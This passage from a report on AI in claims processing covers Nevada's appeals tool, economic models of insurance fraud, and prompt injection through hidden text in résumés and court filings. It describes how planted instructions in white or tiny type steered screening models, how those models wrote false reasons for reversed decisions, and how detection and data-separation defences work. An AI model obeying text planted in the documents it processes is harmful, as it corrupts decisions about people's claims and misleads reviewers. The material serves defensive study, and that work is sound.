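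The referee is the main safeguard. Carl Stanfield, DETR's chief information officer, said in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* that referees have attended the hearing and know what they are looking for. That should help them notice a draft that contradicts the testimony, though perhaps not one that misstates a detail deep in an exhibit. Junggab Son, a computer scientist who reviewed the contract and security documents, worried that reviewers would trust the tool too much. A mistake they missed could be hard to undo because, a legal aid lawyer told Gizmodo, a Nevada court generally cannot replace a referee's findings of fact with its own.

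How long the referee will spend on this check is unclear. Stanfield estimated three to five minutes in May 2025. In March 2026, a DETR spokesperson said 10 to 30 minutes, plus the five minutes the tool needs. A simple ruling takes as little as 10 minutes by hand, so a careful check would save no time on easy cases.

Accounts also conflict on whether the tool is in use. Stanfield spoke in 2025 as if referees were already using it and said it had made the process four times faster. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, claims that the tool cut decision times by up to 75%, the same estimate expressed as a percentage. Yet The Nevada Independent reported in March 2026 that low accuracy had delayed the launch and that DETR would start using the tool in the coming weeks. Bryan Driscoll wrote that spring in *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent,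 that DETR had rolled it out.

The earlier claims may refer to tests or a limited pilot. The tool has probably been in regular use since spring 2026, but Driscoll's column is weak evidence for that, and none of these accounts includes the number of real appeals it has handled. The tool cannot have caused most of the fall in Nevada's appeals backlog, which had dropped from more than 40,000 cases to fewer than 5,000 by September 2024, months before the launch.

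DWP uses AI on appeals in a more limited way. Anderton's slides describe Bundle Builder, a program that sorts and assembles the papers a tribunal needs when a claimant challenges an award. Staff in 26 benefit areas use it. The slides do not mention the program drafting decisions, so a manipulated document could at most be misplaced in the bundle or left out of it.

### Systems that use official data

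Some benefit agencies look for fraud without processing claimants' letters. The Netherlands' System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined data from several government agencies and searched it for anomalies that might point to welfare fraud, until a Dutch court ruled it unlawful in 2020. The US disability model described in section 1 instead scores the application itself.

A slanted letter or a hidden instruction would have had no direct effect on SyRI. But official data is not always independent of the claimant. If a person gives a false address to one agency and that agency passes it on, the address looks like an issuer-verified record although nobody has verified it. A clerical error about an honest person can spread the same way, and she may find it harder to correct than an error in her own letter because she may not know which agency holds it.

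### Manipulation in the official risk sections

None of the three DWP records lists deliberate manipulation by claimants as a risk. For the letter scanner, DWP writes that "No key risk was identified at any stage" of development or live use. DWP says the system encrypts the letters and has no connection to the internet, "to avoid any external intervention". These measures protect against hackers but do not address the content of the letters, which arrive by post and reach the model unaltered.

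The medical matching record is more thorough, listing six risks, including wrong matches, bias and human review that isn't meaningful. All six concern harm that the tool or the department might cause to claimants. Nevada's published safeguards have a similar focus. DETR planned to have a committee monitor the tool for hallucinations and bias, weekly during development and quarterly after launch, and the state controls the encryption keys. The award entry does not mention forged evidence or planted instructions.

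DWP may have considered manipulation and decided that it hardly mattered for tools that cannot award money. It may also have left the subject out because it is reluctant to publish anything that could help people cheat. That reluctance makes sense for a list of phrases and weights, but stating that the team had tested misleading letters would not help anyone cheat. Nevada has less excuse for not mentioning manipulation, because its tool drafts the ruling on whether a claimant gets paid.

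In its record for urgent messages, DWP warns that non-standard spelling could lead to inaccurate predictions. This is the only risk in the DWP records that concerns how claimants write. A tool that searches for set phrases can miss a misspelled plea for help, and people with dyslexia, little English or in distress as they type are among the most likely to write one. DWP responds that staff will eventually reply to every message.

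## Economic models of false and exaggerated claims

Since the 1970s, economists have studied what happens when the person who gains from a claim also supplies the evidence for it. Most of this work concerns insurance, where often only the claimant knows the size of a loss. *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (Picard, 2025) describes two main approaches. In models of costly verification, the insurer can discover the truth if it pays for an investigation. In models of costly falsification, the claimant can spend money or effort to hide the truth permanently.

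### When exaggeration pays

Suppose a burglar takes goods worth £1,000 and the victim claims £1,500, using a forged receipt for the extra £500. If the insurer detects the forgery, it refuses the whole claim. If the chance of detection is q, the exaggerated claim pays £1,500 × (1 − q) on average. An honest claim pays £1,000, which is less than the exaggerated claim's average whenever q is below one third.

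That calculation assumes that forgery costs nothing. If a convincing forgery costs £100, the average return falls to £1,500 × (1 − q) − £100, and exaggeration pays only when q is below about 27% (400 divided by 1,500). An insurer that used to deter this claimant by catching 27% of forgeries must catch 33% once AI tools make forgery free, an increase of a quarter.

The chance of detection is the share of claims the insurer audits multiplied by the share of forgeries an audit catches. If audits catch every forgery, the insurer has to audit one claim in three to deter this claimant. If they catch half, it has to audit two in three. If forgeries improve until audits catch fewer than a third of them, even auditing every claim will not be enough. An improvement in the quality of forgeries can therefore do more damage than a fall in their price.

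Wrongful flags make the problem worse. Suppose audits catch half of the forged claims they examine but also lead the insurer to reject one in ten of the honest ones. An honest claim then pays less than £1,000 on average, and the insurer must audit about 77% of claims instead of 67% to keep honesty the better choice.

For a true loss x, a claimed loss y and a forgery cost k, exaggeration pays when the probability of detection, q, is below (y − x − k)/y. If forgery costs £100, adding £100 or less to a claim never pays, however lax the insurer is. If forgery is free, such small additions can be worthwhile. Someone who has lost nothing (x = 0) risks nothing if the insurer merely refuses the claim, so only a further penalty, such as a fraud marker or prosecution, can deter them. A tenancy applicant whose real payslips would not get her the flat is in much the same position.

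All of this assumes that claimants care only about the average return. A lower risk of detection would probably be enough to deter someone who badly needs the £1,000.

### Costly verification

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) analyses an agreement between two people, one of whom insures the other against an uncertain loss. Only the insured person learns the size of the loss, unless someone pays for verification, which always reveals it. Before the loss happens, they agree on which losses to verify and how much the insurer will pay.

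Without verification, the payment cannot depend on what the claimant reports, because she would always report whatever paid most. Everyone whose loss goes unverified must therefore receive the same amount, which in the insurance version is nothing. Under the best agreement, the insurer verifies and pays for losses above a certain size and the claimant bears smaller ones, as with an ordinary deductible. In one of Townsend's examples, every loss is checked and fully covered when verification is free, and cover shrinks towards nothing as verification becomes more expensive.

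On this reasoning, cheap checking software should help honest people, because an insurer could afford to cover small losses that it now excludes. But Townsend's result requires a check that always reveals the truth. Confirming a bill with the hospital comes fairly close, while checking that an invoice fits the policy, as Allianz's pet insurance system does, is much weaker.

Townsend also showed that verifying claims at random can be better than verifying every claim, because the threat of a check keeps people honest at a lower cost. In theory, if the penalty for being caught is severe enough, very few checks are needed. This is dangerous when checks can be wrong, because an honest person who is wrongly flagged would suffer the same penalty.

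Insurers often prefer to audit only claims above a fixed amount. Müller, Schmeiser and Wagner (2018), in *Insurance Claims Fraud*, warn that this works badly once policyholders, or others such as car repairers, learn the limit, because they can then keep inflated claims just below it. Müller and colleagues also find that an insurer trying to minimise its costs may not want to eliminate exaggeration, because audits cost money too.

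### Commitment and red flags

Picard's *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud* (1996) models a competitive market in which insurers cannot tell honest policyholders from opportunists. The outcome depends on whether insurers can credibly commit to carrying out the audit strategy they announce.

If audits deterred every opportunist, every audited claim would be honest and the insurer would waste the money it spent on auditing. The insurer would be tempted to stop, and opportunists who expected this would start cheating again. For example, if an audit costs £50 and exposes any false claim for £1,500, it pays for itself only when at least one audited claim in thirty is false. If the insurer cannot commit to auditing in advance, some fraud therefore has to persist to make auditing worthwhile. Picard found that honest policyholders lose out as a result, and that the loss can be large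 enough to close the market. A shared agency that took over the cost of monitoring would reduce the problem.

Insurers usually send a claim to investigators when it shows enough warning signs, and rarely choose audits at random. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) showed that this can be the best strategy, because claimants who cannot fully control the warning signs cannot be sure whether they will be audited. The best strategy includes some audits that lose money on average, because they deter fraud by other claimants. The paper therefore argues against running a fraud investigation unit as a profit centre.

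Dionne and colleagues applied the model to theft and collision claims at a large European car insurer. An average claim cost €1,284, an audit cost €280 and an estimated 8% of claims were fraudulent. The best strategy used 13 warning signs and audited 67% of fraudulent claims and 4% of honest ones, or 9.2% of all claims. It saved €21 million on about 500,000 claims, or 41% of the cost of fraud.

About 58% of the audits found fraud, which leaves roughly 19,000 honest claimants under investigation. The model assumes that investigators clear all of them, and it includes the €280 the insurer spends on each but not the claimant's delay or distress. The data may also overstate investigators' reliability, because the researchers counted 673 files as fraudulent when some were only suspected of fraud. The best audit rate was about 16% for a group with only third-party cover, against 6% for people with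 neither of the two personal risk factors in the model, so an honest driver with only third-party cover would be more likely to face an investigation.

Forgers can also learn to avoid warning signs. Suppose mismatched fonts appear in 30% of forged invoices and 5% of genuine ones. If nine out of ten forgers learn to fix their fonts, the sign appears in only 3% of forgeries. It is then more common in genuine invoices than in forged ones, and an insurer that keeps using it will mostly investigate honest people. Dionne and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that manipulation is not too widespread, which AI tools may make harder to defend.

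### Costly falsification

Crocker and Morgan (1998), in *Is Honesty the Best Policy?*, applied costly falsification to insurance. In their model, the insurer knows that a loss occurred but not how large it was, and the claimant can spend resources to inflate it. Crocker and Tennyson (2002), in *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, extended the approach to liability claims, where the claimant seeks money from someone else's insurer. Under this approach, the claimant can hide the true loss permanently, so audits do not deter anyone and the insurer can only choose how much to pay for each amount claimed.

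A claimant in such a model keeps exaggerating until the next pound costs as much to support as it brings in. Suppose the cost of supporting each extra pound rises steadily from zero and reaches £1 when the exaggeration reaches £500. If the insurer pays every extra pound claimed in full, claimants will exaggerate by £500. If software halves the cost, they will exaggerate by £1,000. To bring the exaggeration back to £500, the insurer would have to pay only 50p for each extra pound claimed.

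Crocker and Tennyson found that the best payment schedule underpays claims in this way, up to the point where it would provoke too many lawsuits and complaints of bad faith. This policy hurts honest claimants. In the example, someone whose true loss is £1,000 larger than a neighbour's receives only £500 more.

Insurers could instead assume that everyone exaggerates by £500 and deduct that sum from every claim. People who exaggerated by £500 would then end up with their true loss minus what they spent on exaggerating, while those who told the truth would receive £500 too little.

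The available evidence mostly determines whether the verification or falsification model fits a case better. A salary usually leaves a record verified by its issuer, which a forged payslip cannot change. The contents of a fridge after a power cut, or how much pain someone was in last week, may leave no such record. In those cases, AI that makes a false account more convincing moves the insurer closer to the situation Crocker and Morgan model, in which more auditing does not help.

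### Rules that claimants can learn

Computer scientists have studied a related problem, in which people alter the data given to a classifier to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury chooses a rule. The Contestant, who knows the rule, can alter his data at a cost before the Jury applies it. The Jury wants to classify him correctly according to his original data.

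Suppose a landlord wants tenants earning at least £3,000 a month, and every applicant is able and willing to overstate their income by up to £300. If the landlord's software accepts anyone who shows £3,000, people earning as little as £2,700 will get in. A landlord who expects this can raise the threshold to £3,300, which only people earning at least £3,000 can reach. The rule is then accurate as long as everyone exaggerates, but it refuses an honest applicant who earns £3,100 and says so.

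For certain kinds of manipulation cost, Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn a nearly optimal rule. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, in general, no efficient method can find even a locally best rule, meaning one that small changes would not improve, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. An agency therefore cannot count on calculating a rule that stays accurate after claimants adapt.

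Keeping the rule secret, as DWP does with its letter scanner's thresholds, helps somewhat, but people can learn it from repeated attempts, advisers or other applicants. Organised fraudsters and well-connected claimants are likely to learn it before first-time claimants do.

Behaviour is also harder to interpret when some people can adapt it more easily than others. *Muddled Information* (2019), by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, models people who differ in how they would behave if nobody were judging them, which is what the observer wants to know, and in how easily they can improve on that behaviour. As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, behaviour reveals more about people's skill at manipulation and less about what the observer wants to know.

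In a simplified model, a claimant's triage score equals need + s × skill, where s measures how strongly people are tempted to manipulate. If need and skill are unrelated and have equal variance, need explains 1/(1 + s²) of the variance in scores, which is all of it when s is 0, half when s is 1 and a fifth when s is 2. If everyone were equally skilled, the agency could recover each person's need by subtracting the effect of skill. It can't do this when skill varies, so a claimant with moderate problems and a practised adviser may score higher than someone in serious difficulty who writes plainly.

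Access to a chatbot could narrow these differences by giving everyone similar help, or widen them if some people use it much better than others. Either outcome is consistent with the theory.

### Cover letters after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) offers some evidence of what happens when good writing takes little effort. It uses job applications from Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online tasks, to compare the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The sample contains about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024.

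The researchers had a language model grade how well each application responded to the job advertised. It scored each application 0, 1 or 2 on nine points, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the task. Applications nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for being tailored. They estimated effort from the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half.

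In that period, a one-standard-deviation increase in the score raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, for jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Better-tailored applications generally took more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored application, and tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, higher scores were associated with less effort.

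Galdin and Silbert then modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if written applications carried no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%. These figures do not measure how hiring actually changed after ChatGPT.

The clearest parallel is with systems that use the quality or detail of a claimant's account as a sign of sincerity. If a chatbot can supply the detail, that sign should become less useful, as tailoring did on Freelancer.com. Tenancy applications are probably the closest match because applicants also compete with one another and may send landlords a personal letter.

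The harm to able workers is less likely to carry over. The effort put into an application may indicate a programmer's ability, but it is weak evidence of whether a ceiling collapsed, and a seriously ill person may write a worse letter because of the illness. Losing this signal could make benefit decisions fairer. Employers on Freelancer.com had few alternatives, since a worker's visible characteristics, such as ratings, explained only about 3% of the estimated differences in ability. An insurer or agency can often get a record verified by its issuer instead. The study measured how well applications were tailored, not whether they were true, so it offers no evidence that AI increased the number of false statements.

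### Why many people stay honest

Lammers and Schiller (2010) point out that the standard verification and falsification models assume claimants are selfish and amoral. If that were true, nearly everyone would exaggerate whenever the expected gain was positive, but experiments suggest that many people do not.

Feess, Nguyen and Noy (2025), in *Is Investment in Prevention Correlated with Insurance Fraud?*, ran an online experiment with 956 participants. People who suffered a loss could report a larger one and receive more money from another participant, who played the insurer. They knew that nobody could detect the lie. About 47% inflated the loss, whereas the standard model predicts that all of them would. Describing the situation as insurance rather than in neutral terms made no difference.

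*Do higher insurance premiums provoke larger reported losses?* (Morrison and Ruffle, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment that compared insured and uninsured participants. Insured participants could gain by overstating a loss that only they could see, but they reported only slightly larger losses than the uninsured, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results may not match behaviour in real claims. In the first experiment, the money came from another participant, and people may feel less guilt about taking money from a company. But participants only had to report a false number, and some who would do that might refuse to forge a receipt.

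Honesty also depends on circumstances. Feess and colleagues cite an experiment in which higher deductibles led to more misreporting, perhaps because people felt entitled to recover some of their money. If so, the deductible that is optimal in Townsend's model because it saves on checks may also encourage exaggeration. Outside the laboratory, Zanghieri found that changes in the labour market affect insurance fraud both directly and by weakening the influence of social norms.

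Dionne and colleagues allow for honesty by giving each person a moral cost of committing fraud. In the burglary example, suppose the insurer detects 30% of forgeries. When a forgery costs £100, exaggerating brings £950 on average, less than the £1,000 for an honest claim. When forgery is free, exaggerating brings £1,050, so people whose moral cost is below £50 would exaggerate and everyone else would stay honest. How much fraud rises therefore depends on how many people have a moral cost that low, which none of these experiments measured.

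## Hidden text addressed to the model: experiments and real cases

Hidden text can take a claimant even less effort than an AI-made forgery. Anyone who can edit a document can add it, and the visible page stays the same, so every fact on it may be true. Whether it works depends on the software that processes the file. Most of the evidence comes from job applications and court filings, because researchers and judges have looked for hidden text there and found it.

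### Requests planted in résumés

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested how language models that screen job applicants respond to orders from people with no authority to give them. They used 14 job descriptions from India, for roles ranging from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. For each role, a language model wrote a résumé with every required qualification and nothing extra. The researchers then made 14 variants of each résumé by deleting up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. This gave them 210 résumés, and they knew which candidates qualified.

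The researchers first had four publicly downloadable models judge all 210 résumés with no manipulation. They then planted requests inside résumés and had the same models shortlist or reject each candidate. They do not state how many résumés they used in the second test.

Some of the planted requests asked outright for a favourable decision. Others claimed that a manager had waived the missing qualifications. A subtler kind did not mention the decision and instead tried to loosen the standard of evidence, so that loosely related experience would count as the experience the job required. The models received each résumé as plain text, without colours or font sizes, so the results apply equally to hidden instructions and to instructions in plain view. (Experiments on wording, covered in the next section, deal with visible self-promotion and include a direct override as a check.)

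With no controls, about 96% of the planted requests succeeded. The researchers then warned the model, in the operator's instructions, to treat the résumé as evidence about the candidate and never as a source of orders. In some tests they also put markers at the start and end of the résumé. In others they replaced every space in it with a special character, a technique called datamarking, so that the applicant's text looked different from the operator's throughout. When the hiring rules, permissions and applicant's text were separated in this way, the success rate fell below 6%.

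Those two figures do not apply to every model. Without controls, three of the four models often followed the planted instructions. With the warning alone, GPT-OSS-120B followed none of them. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved greatly when the researchers combined the warning with datamarking, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following the planted instructions even then. An insurer that used the same controls on a different model could therefore get much less protection than the 6% figure suggests.

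Roy and colleagues also tested requests from staff who lacked permission to change the hiring rules. The models complied 65% of the time when they weren't told who could change what, about 6% of the time with explicit permission rules, and about 1% when the system also marked the staff member's text. Three of the four models still accepted every request from an authorised administrator. This matters for claims work because supervisors sometimes need to make exceptions, and a control that blocked every unusual request would harm claimants with unusual cases.

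### When the reasons change

The models also had to explain which qualifications each candidate met. Roy and colleagues compared 2,191 pairs of outputs for the same résumé, with and without a manipulative request written in the résumé or made by a staff member. The request reversed the decision in 93 pairs, and in all 93 the stated reasons had a new fault, such as listing a missing qualification as met. In 8 of the other 2,098 pairs, the reasons had a new fault even though the decision stayed the same.

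| Model | Planted requests, with controls | Decisions reversed, of all pairs | New faults in the reasons, decision unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | Far fewer succeeded | 42 of 533 | 5 of 491 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Far fewer succeeded | 24 of 630 | 3 of 606 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | Many still succeeded | 19 of 411 | 0 of 392 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | None succeeded | 8 of 617 | 0 of 609 |

This kind of corruption was rare, at eight in 2,098 (about one in 260), but it could still do harm in a claims system that keeps the model's summary on file. For example, a planted instruction might fail to get a burglary claim paid automatically, so the claim goes to an adjuster as it should, but the summary now lists a police report that was never in the file. A check that only compared decisions would count the attack as a failure. The 93 reversals are a different problem, because false reasons can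 make a wrong decision look well supported. A reviewer would have to open the original document to discover that the reasons were false.

The experiment probably understates what a determined person could achieve. The researchers used a fixed set of requests, whereas a real attacker with access to the same model could try many versions and keep the one that worked. Most claimants, however, have no such access and don't know which model an insurer uses, or whether it uses one.

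### Hidden text in 196,682 real résumés

Roy and colleagues wrote the planted requests themselves, so their rates measure how models react, not how often applicants try this. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. About 83,000 came from its candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,000 came from employers' application systems and went back to July 2019. One of the researchers works at hireEZ, which now uses their detectors in its products.

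The detectors rely on how a PDF stores text. The file records each character along with its size, colour and position. A PDF viewer uses all of this to draw the page, but extraction software may keep only the characters. Such software therefore extracts white text on a white page like any other text, even though a recruiter can't see it.

One detector first applies simple rules to check whether any text is too small to see, is too close in colour to its background, or leaves almost no mark on the page. These rules flag about 2% of résumés. A language model then examines only the flagged passages and judges whether each was a deliberate attempt to influence screening or an accident of formatting. The other detector turns every page into an image and gives a vision-language model both the images and the extracted text. The model looks for words that appear in the text but not in the images.

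Both detectors successfully processed 62,029 résumés, and both flagged 517 of them as containing deliberate hidden text. The researchers checked 100 of these 517 by hand and confirmed them all. They also confirmed 60 of 100 cases flagged only by the rule-based detector and 41 of 85 flagged only by the image-based one. Overall, the rule-based detector had a precision of 86% and the image-based detector 93%.

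The researchers ran the faster, rule-based detector on the full collection, and it flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. They overstate the result by calling it a conservative lower bound. If 14% of the flags were false alarms, as in the sample, the detector found about 1,750 real cases, or 0.9%. It may also have missed some cases. The researchers found no hidden text in 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both detectors had passed, but a sample that small could miss hidden text in up to 3% of them. That would be about 1,800 résumés, twice as many as the detectors flagged when both were run. The true share could be slightly below 1% or several times higher.

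More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden keywords, mostly lists of skills, with no instructions. Some applicants had copied the job advertisement's requirements. Such text can influence a program that searches for terms or sorts a résumé into fields, and applicants were already using it in 2019, before language models were common in hiring. Most of what the paper calls prompt injection is therefore closer to the older practice of stuffing documents with search terms.

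Among the flagged résumés, 9.5% in the candidate-matching data and 4.3% in the older collection contained instructions. The total was about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400 of all those examined. Most combined several known tricks, and over a quarter contained only a bare request. The researchers found none of the near-nonsense strings that computer scientists optimise in laboratories to steer particular models.

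In the longer dataset, the flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the candidate-matching data, it fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. The estimated number of manipulated résumés in the matching product did keep rising, because applications grew faster than the share fell. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity drove the rise in 2024 and that applicants later became more afraid of being caught, but they did not test either explanation.

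The study has no data on who got an interview or a job, and the researchers chose not to test the hidden text on live screening systems. The data therefore don't show whether the applicants gained anything, and some may have lost a job they would otherwise have got.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

In October 2025, Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in a Connecticut court, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, among other things. Late the following July, Elliott filed documents containing passages in tiny white type. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the passages told any AI system that processed the filing to agree with Elliott, and asked for the clerk's earlier refusal of a motion to be reversed.

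The hidden passages left odd gaps on the page. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader Jr. noticed the white space while reviewing the docket on paper, while 404 Media credits someone working for the court. In both accounts, a person found the text from the look of the page, without detection software.

Spader ordered Elliott to explain. Elliott kept hiding text in later filings, including a joke and a link to a cartoon clip. The law firm Alston & Bird describes this later text as nonsense, not further instructions to AI. At the hearing, Elliott said the original instructions were an audit of the court's AI systems, but Spader did not believe this. Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* quotes the judge's reasoning that Elliott could have addressed the court's use of AI in visible words, and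 that hiding the instruction was itself evidence of a malicious purpose.

On 6 August 2026, Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically, so Elliott must now file on paper. The lawsuit continues. The penalty was apparently the first a US court had imposed on a litigant for trying to manipulate its AI tools. Spader compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge, because the other side could not see it or respond to it.

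The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text could not have affected a ruling, but the judge still punished the attempt. He himself used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian ruling and a legal database's AI tools to check his authorities while preparing the decision. He also welcomed honest use of chatbots by people who cannot afford a lawyer, which would include most claimants who use a chatbot to draft an appeal.

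404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott and, when asked, replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This is weak evidence that such attempts fail, because it is one trial of one product and the journalists report no comparison with the same motion without the hidden text.

Elliott pointed out that faint grey text could survive printing and scanning, in which case a paper rule would not fully prevent a repeat.

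### Courts where AI does process the filings

Brazilian courts use AI much more widely. CNJ's *Nota Técnica 0004183-33.2026.2.00.0000* (2026), a note from the council that oversees Brazil's courts, describes a case in a labour court in the state of Pará where the court's AI tool, Galileu, detected hidden commands in the document that opened the lawsuit. Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspect content, which the judge then checked.

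The hidden text in that case may have been aimed at the opposing lawyer's AI rather than the court's. OAB-MT, a state branch of Brazil's bar association, explains that the text told an AI to answer the petition superficially and not to dispute its documents, and answering a petition is the opposing lawyer's job. The court fined those responsible about R$84,250, or 10% of the value of the case. In insurance, too, a claimant's file may pass through several organisations, such as a loss adjuster, an outside law firm and a medical reviewer. Each may use its own software, so an insurer that protects only its own model leaves the other organisations exposed.

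Ferraz (2026), in *Prompt injection no TJMG*, reports that judges in Minas Gerais fined two lawyers in May 2026. One hid text in the footers of an appeal to make summaries favour his client. The other hid an order to grant his requests without careful analysis. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*, reports that two Supreme Court justices voted in September to fine a lawyer in that court's first such case. The lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed "anguish", and one of the justices denied using AI for his votes.

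Brazil's Superior Court of Justice had found at least 11 affected cases in four states by June, Ferraz reports. By November it had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, according to Bonin (2026), *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*. One case can contain several filings, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The court had also announced that it was mapping past attempts, which would raise the count even if litigants had not changed their behaviour.

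In several of these cases a lawyer hid the text, and the client may not have known. The same could happen to a claimant whose file comes from a repairer, a claims company or a letting agent.

### Insurance, benefits and tenancy

Brief searches in English and Portuguese found no confirmed case of hidden text in a real insurance claim or a claim to Brazil's social security institute, but they could have missed one. The searches did not cover tenancy applications or benefit agencies in other countries.

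The case closest to a customer's claim against a financial firm comes from São Paulo. *Indicação nº 61/2026* (2026), a paper from IAB, a Brazilian lawyers' institute, cites a report that a judge there found a prompt injection in a petition against a bank and demanded an explanation. Some of the 40 filings at the Superior Court of Justice might also concern insurance or benefits.

Software companies have described what an attack on a claim might look like. SwiftCase's *Prompt injection arrives by email* (2026) describes a hypothetical engineer's report with white text on its fourth page instructing an AI agent to mark the claim as settled. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Exploits Invisible PDF Text to Pass Credit Score Analysis* demonstrates hidden text in a mock credit check, which resembles part of a tenancy screening. Neither example involves a real claimant, and both come from companies that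 have products to sell.

The lack of confirmed cases is only modest evidence that claimants don't hide instructions in their documents. Insurers rarely publish the manipulation they find. An insurer that never compares the visible page with the extracted text would not find hidden instructions, since a claim that succeeded because of one would look like an ordinary paid claim.

The findings about how models behave should carry over to insurance better than the other evidence from hiring and the courts. A language model receives a repair invoice in the same way as a résumé, and the weakness that Roy and colleagues measured does not depend on the subject. The effect may well be larger or smaller, because an insurer's model, instructions and documents are different.

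The 1% figure from hireEZ applies less well to insurance claims. A job applicant can reuse one file for a hundred vacancies and, if caught, usually loses only that vacancy. An insurance claimant typically makes one claim and has much more to lose. Keywords also suit hiring especially well because employers search for listed skills. Hidden keywords would do little for a claimant whose invoice a program checks only for a date and a total.

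Tenancy applications are closer to hiring, because applicants compete and send similar files to many landlords. But these files are mostly payslips and bank statements, where figures matter more than keywords. Some landlords also already pay for software that checks files for signs of editing. Benefit appeals, such as those Nevada's system drafts rulings for, are closer to the court cases.

Hidden text is also a risky form of dishonesty, since it stays in the file. An exaggerated account of pain may never be provably false, whereas anyone who copies the text out of the PDF may find the hidden instruction. Adding the text takes almost no effort, but the chance of detection can be very high if the insurer looks. That risk should deter people who know about it, although Elliott kept hiding text after a judge had warned against it.

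If one claim document in 1,400 contained an instruction, as in the résumés, an insurer with 100,000 documents would receive about 70. The controls would cut the number its model followed from about 68, at a 96% success rate, to about four, at 6%. Even four could matter if each led to a large payment. This is only an illustration, because both rates come from requests that researchers wrote and nobody knows how many claim documents contain instructions.

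### Processing only what a person can see

The most direct defence is to turn every page into an image and process only the images. White text on a white page then never reaches the model. Fullerton Health's system already works from page images, although its developers chose that design to handle photos and scans, not to stop hidden text.

An insurer that discards the text inside a digital invoice to avoid hidden instructions, and relies on OCR instead, may get more amounts wrong for honest claimants. The embedded text is exact, while OCR can misread a figure even on a clean page. The insurer could instead extract the text, compare it with the image and investigate only the differences, as the hireEZ detectors do.

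The comparison can be cheap. Zhang and colleagues report that the rule-based detector took an average of 1.35 seconds and cost a hundredth of a US cent per résumé, while the image-based one took 25 seconds and cost 1.3 cents. The image-based detector also tended to time out on documents of more than 20 pages. That would be a serious drawback for medical claims, because a person is likely to overlook something in a long bundle of records.

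Tools that search only for suspicious wording did badly. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. One detector caught 7 of the 100, another caught 5, and the third caught 87 but also flagged more than 9,000 genuine résumés. A hidden list of skills is worded just like a visible one, so the wording gave these tools little evidence of manipulation. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes another tool, built to find hidden prompts in documents.

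Even a good comparison will flag some innocent files. The false alarms at hireEZ came mainly from decorative text, unusual headers and fragments of watermarks left by conversion software. Claimants often use free converters and phone scanning apps, and many of these apps make scans searchable by adding an invisible copy of the words. A rule against all invisible text would therefore flag ordinary scanned letters. Comparing the meaning of the two versions avoids this, because the invisible copy matches the visible page.

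The problem is worse when deliberate hidden text is rare. The rule-based detector wrongly flagged about 0.18% of genuine résumés. If 100 out of 100,000 claim documents contained deliberate hidden text, a detector with that error rate would also flag about 180 of the others, so most of its flags would be wrong even if it caught all 100 real cases.

Page images also don't protect against an instruction that a person could see but probably won't, such as a sentence in ordinary type on page 40 of a hospital file. A vision-language model may still treat that sentence as an order.

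### Separating evidence from orders

Guarding against visible instructions requires the kind of separation that Roy and colleagues tested. CNJ recommends this separation to Brazil's courts. It asks them to treat all filings as untrusted data, keep suspect content apart from the visible text and log what the system does. TJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG nº 19/2026* (2026), from the state court of Acre, adopts a protocol of 11 rules that judges and staff paste in at the start of each session with an AI tool. Under these rules, only the user can give orders, and the model treats everything in the case file as inert. If the file and the user's request seem to conflict, the model should ask the user.

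Judges can use the protocol without waiting for a supplier to change its software. But its instructions sit in the same stream of text as the documents, much like the warning in Roy and colleagues' experiment. That warning stopped one model from following any of the planted requests, but another kept following them even with datamarking added. A court or insurer would have to test the protocol on its own model, and again after every update.

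Separation does not stop hidden keywords. Under these controls, the model is supposed to use the applicant's text as evidence, and that text includes any hidden list of skills. The same applies to a hidden sentence in a benefit claim that describes a symptom instead of giving an order. Only a comparison with the visible page would reveal either. An agency that relied only on the best available separation would have missed more than 90% of the manipulated résumés at hireEZ.

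### Limiting what the model can decide

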